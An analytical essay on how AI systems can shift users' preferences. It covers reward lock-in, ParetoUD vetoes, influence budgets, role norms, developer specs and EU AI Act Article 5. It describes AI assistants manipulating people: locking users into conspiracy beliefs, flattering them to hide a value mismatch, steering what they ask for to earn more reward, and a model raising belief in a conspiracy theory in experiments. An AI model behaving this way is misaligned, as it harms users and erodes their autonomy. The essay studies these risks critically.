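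Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Suppose the ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each day as a poet and none to any other day. By that count, the assistant can score close to 1,000 over 100 days by quickly making him a poet and then urging him every day to continue. This moves him away from the preferences the assistant is serving, because being a poet makes him stop wanting to be one. In Carroll and colleagues' version, Derek the poet gives each further step, here a day, −10 points. The 100 days therefore total nearly −1,000 when scored by his feelings at the time.

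The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. An assistant with the real-time objective would leave him alone. One could defend the assistant by pointing out that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. That defence is fair during his first month as a poet, but much weaker after several years, when he knows what the life is like and his younger self did not.

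Serving original preferences can also produce what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, where a system keeps a person in a cognitive state she would otherwise have left. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the initial objective rewards showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest, the system would score best by drawing him back in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a man who approved of his own unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging them, even if he had been about to question them.

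Asking people about their preferences again from time to time may not help. If a company retrained its system every year on Bob's latest preferences, it would find each year that he wanted more conspiracy theories, because the system had kept him wanting them.

### A veto for every version of a person

With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to allow welcome influence without defining legitimate influence. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could come about would score it at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning it can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

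Some influence is easy to allow because the person prefers it both before and after her preferences change. Suppose a girl rates an hour with an AI piano tutor 5 and an hour without it 3, and would rate them 9 and 2 if she came to love the piano. She prefers the tutor in both cases, so it may teach her even though it will change what she wants.

In Bob's case, by contrast, only inaction passes. Over three steps, the original Bob gives inaction 30 points, but he gives −80 to a policy that shows him one conspiracy theory and does nothing in the other two steps. Inaction always passes because it is never worse than itself. The original Bob rejects every other policy, and his later self's enthusiasm can't outweigh this because each version of him has a veto. The tired woman's scores match Bob's, so the AI personal trainer can never nudge her either, although many people would want it to.

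The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that the system could produce but never will. A more persuasive system can produce more of these versions, and each additional version can only rule policies out. The rule is therefore likely to be strictest for the systems with the most power over people, which could be an advantage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only policy that passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. But an assistant that talks to someone for a year could probably change her into someone who objects to something it did, so a company that followed the rule strictly would have little to sell, and it would also have to decide what counts as inaction.

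### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences. They compare a user's preferences with the system to her preferences under a baseline that the designer chooses. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the two at time *t*, averaging over the different ways that things might go. Their "bounded influence" constraint has two parts:

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

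Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

The first part caps the distance at any one time. The second gives the system a total budget, *B*. Kanwal and Tran offer no figures. In a hypothetical example with a cap of 6 and a budget of 12, a user's liking for reassurance would stay at 50 on a 100-point scale under the baseline, but her assistant raises it by one point a week.

| Week | Baseline | With the assistant | Distance | Budget used |
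| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 54 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 15 |

The assistant stays under the cap throughout but exceeds the budget in the fifth week. Stopping at 54 wouldn't have been enough, because a distance of 4 uses 4 points every week. To stay within 12, the assistant would have to bring her back to 52 or less in week five and all the way to 50 after that. A limit on influence can therefore require the system to undo changes, including ones the user is glad of. The change in the girl who learns to love the piano would eventually use up any fixed budget, unless the baseline also included a good teacher.

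The formula has two other odd features. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it compares the user with the baseline rather than with herself a week earlier, so the assistant could move her by 6 points in the first week. Averaging also cancels out changes in opposite directions. If the assistant is equally likely to move her to 70 or to 30, her average is still 50 and the formula registers no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would register it, because it compares the probabilities of all the paths she might take. A designer could fix both by limiting the change from week to week and comparing whole distributions instead of averages.

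The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some products and a human tutor for educational ones. But if a company used a typical rival's assistant as the baseline, and that assistant would also have moved the user to 55, every distance in the table would be zero. If all companies in an industry measured influence this way, they would never detect a drift that all their products shared.

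Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with four other constraints. One requires that the user still endorses how things went, judging by her preferences at the end. Alone, this would share the weakness of the final objective, but the budget makes it more reliable by limiting how much the system can change the preferences she judges by. Another constraint forbids the system to increase, on average, the factual errors that shape her preferences. Because it concerns what she ends up believing, it would cover a chatbot that misled people using only true statements, unlike an instruction to be accurate.

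To apply these objectives or rules, a company would have to estimate preferences it can't observe directly and predict how they would have developed. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the budget or the measure of distance, and they acknowledge that choosing each one involves a judgement about what matters. They also accept that a limit on change relative to non-intervention would be wrong for someone whose preferences are already harming her, such as an addict.

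### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose role-based norms for AI assistants. An assistant would still learn what its user wants, but the norms would determine how it should help her. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows her preferences for certain, and it doesn't apply preferences from one setting to another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to her and helps her make informed decisions. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's values, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

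They argue that RLHF already works partly like this. Paid raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they apply a standard instead of reporting what they would enjoy. A user's thumbs-up is closer to a report of what she enjoyed. Seen this way, OpenAI's decision to reward thumbs-up clicks in April 2025 moved training away from a standard and towards preferences that the product could affect.

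Fixed norms would weaken the feedback loop in the four-step argument, because a rule against flattery would stay the same even if a user came to love flattery. But people write the norms, and AI may change what those people want too. A norm against manipulation also requires a definition of manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that an assistant might try to influence what people ask for. If training gives it 9 points for a good recipe and 5 for a good tax return, and it tries to maximize its total across all conversations, it has an incentive to steer users from taxes towards cooking. They suggest designing assistants that rank different ways of doing a tax return but don't rank tax returns against recipes. Such an assistant would gain nothing by changing the request, though they say it remains unclear how to build one at scale.

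They don't think a majority vote is always the right way to decide an assistant's norms. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, for example, but the writers who own the stories could reasonably claim a veto.

Developers have so far consulted the public on a much smaller scale. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, to review how its models behaved on questions of value. Where their views differed from its Model Spec, OpenAI decided which of the resulting proposals to accept, adopting some and setting others aside for practical reasons.

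### Assistants that let values change

If circumstances change, an assistant that holds a person to her old values can harm her without either of them detecting it. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Google DeepMind researchers, raising the assistant's influence from 0.1 to 0.5 at the default settings triples the distance between a user's values and the ones that would suit her, from 0.08 to 0.24. But she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time in both cases, because its values and hers lag behind the change together and match as well as before. A company that tracked only usage would see no difference.

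Flattery could hide even a large mismatch. The researchers add a number between 0 and 1 for how much flattery shrinks the mismatch the user perceives. With a mismatch of 0.5, a user who judged accurately would rely on the assistant 29% of the time, but she would rely on it 78% of the time if the flattery number were 0.8.

The researchers conclude that no fixed strength of influence is best in a changing environment. They favour assistants that adapt over time, allow for a variety of values and can reason about them.

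However, an assistant that adapts quickly will follow any change in a user's values, including changes caused by another system's manipulation. This does little lasting harm in the model, because experience keeps moving each user towards values that suit her circumstances. A real company would have to decide which changes its assistant should follow.

Every one of these proposals therefore still depends on the designer's judgement, in the form of a baseline, a budget, a norm or a view about which changes are for the better. This is a good objection to any claim that a method is neutral, but a weaker objection to setting limits, because a company that trains on clicks has also decided whose evaluation counts, without writing the decision down. Outsiders can dispute a written budget of 12 points, for example by asking why it isn't 5.

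### What developers have written

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about influence, though neither sets a numerical budget. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should also encourage people to think independently instead of depending on it. Anthropic does accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

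Anthropic adds a test of openness, which holds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is well suited to hidden influence but would do less for someone like Zaire, who understood the advertisements that affected her. The rule against exploiting weaknesses might protect her. An assistant may also have affected what a person would endorse on reflection.

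OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and organises its guidance around five values. One is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is more ambitious than leaving people's preferences alone, because an assistant that makes someone better at choosing also influences them.

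A new part of the Spec covers how models should use past conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer. This could help a model tell a user's settled aims from passing whims. But if those conversations helped form the user's preferences, the model will be learning partly from its own earlier influence.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and makes the final decision about such rules, while developers and users give instructions within the boundaries it sets. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This gives a model little licence to decide by itself what people ought to want, but it leaves a great deal to a company with its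 own interests. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of its aims.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Changing preferences produce many difficult cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. An assistant faithful to her intentions could follow her earlier request and refuse, or follow her present one and place the order. Appealing to "human agency" doesn't resolve the conflict either, because people exercise agency both when they commit themselves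 in advance and when they change their minds.

### What European law forbids

Companies can rewrite their own rules, but they can't rewrite the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, provided that all of these conditions hold:

- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
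- They cause someone to take a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

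The words "or the effect" matter for systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better human feedback. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising and lawful psychological treatment are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so the therapy chatbot that helps a man overcome his fear of company should be allowed.

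The ban in Article 5 protects decisions more than preferences. If the flattering assistant led a man to put his savings into a hopeless business plan, a regulator could point to a particular decision and a serious loss. If it only gave him a lasting preference for advisers who praise him, there might be neither, and the ban would probably not apply. The ban would be even harder to apply to a gradual shift in what millions of people want, with little harm to any one of them.

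The law also needs a baseline for what a person would otherwise have decided and a threshold for how much harm is significant. But regulators and courts determine both, so the company isn't the only judge of its own conduct.

### Written rules and observed behaviour

A published rule is good evidence of what a company wants people to think it intends, and some evidence of what it actually intends. It is much weaker evidence of how the company's models behave. OpenAI discouraged flattery in its Model Spec before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI also said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 revision and that it is exploring new training methods.

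The experiments by Costello and colleagues allow a rough comparison of companies' rules with their models' behaviour. OpenAI had promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or undermining human autonomy, in an earlier version of the Spec reposted on the developer site CSDN. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually didn't comply, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, released after Anthropic published its constitution, greatly increased people's belief in it. Anthropic lets Claude write one-sided arguments on request, but the people Claude was persuading had not requested any.

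The two models should have behaved alike if only the published rules mattered. The experiments also do not establish that OpenAI's rule caused GPT-5.2 to refuse, since the company may have trained the model against conspiracy theories for other reasons. To isolate a rule's effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the rule and one without.

Rules about agency and independent thinking are harder to test than rules about conspiracy theories, because replies that look respectful may still leave someone less able to decide alone after a year. The study of Claude.ai conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to measuring this in ordinary use. Their data come from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so the same analysis of later conversations could show whether severe potential for distorted value judgements has become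 rarer. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential highly, so a company that asks its model to encourage independent thinking may be rewarding it for discouraging that thinking if it also trains the model on thumbs-up clicks.
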